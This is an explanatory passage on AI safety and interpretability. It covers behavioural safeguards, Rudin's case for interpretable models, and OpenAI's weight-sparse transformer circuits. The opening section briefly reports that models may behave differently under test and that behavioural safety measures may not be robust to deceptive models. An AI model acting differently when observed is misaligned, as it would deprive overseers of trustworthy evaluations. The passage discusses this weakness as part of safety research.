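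Many safeguards do not require knowing what a neuron represents. An engineer can deny an AI agent permission to delete files, require a person to approve payments, or test the system on thousands of cases. As long as such limits hold, they work even if the model's aims are unknown.

The approach is weakest when a system behaves differently under test, or when its work is too complex for people to judge by its results. Barez and colleagues argue that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive models. Hendrycks and Hiscott still see a use for internal evidence, and favour methods that find and change broad patterns of activation. Those methods need the same checks as any other probe or steering experiment.

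### Building models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that designers should start with models people can understand, rather than try to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and a judge or doctor may not know when.

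One of Rudin's examples is predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. A short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts used. She says such results are common when the data consist of meaningful items like age. Her argument is much harder to apply to language, because nobody has written a short list of rules that can translate a novel or repair a program.

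In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a language model itself more readable. During training, they forced most weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections for a reader to follow.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a program with the same mark that opened it, either single or double. The part of the network responsible had 12 units and 9 connections, and works roughly as follows:

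1. One early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The same head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

Across a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error, which makes them easier to read. The researchers could also check the circuits by removing everything else from the model. But the tasks were simple and chosen by hand, so the models' other behaviour may be much harder to trace.

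Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser improved readability but reduced capability. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that a person could read the first to learn about the second. The early results were promising, but anyone relying on this method would have to show that the two models compute the answer in the same way.
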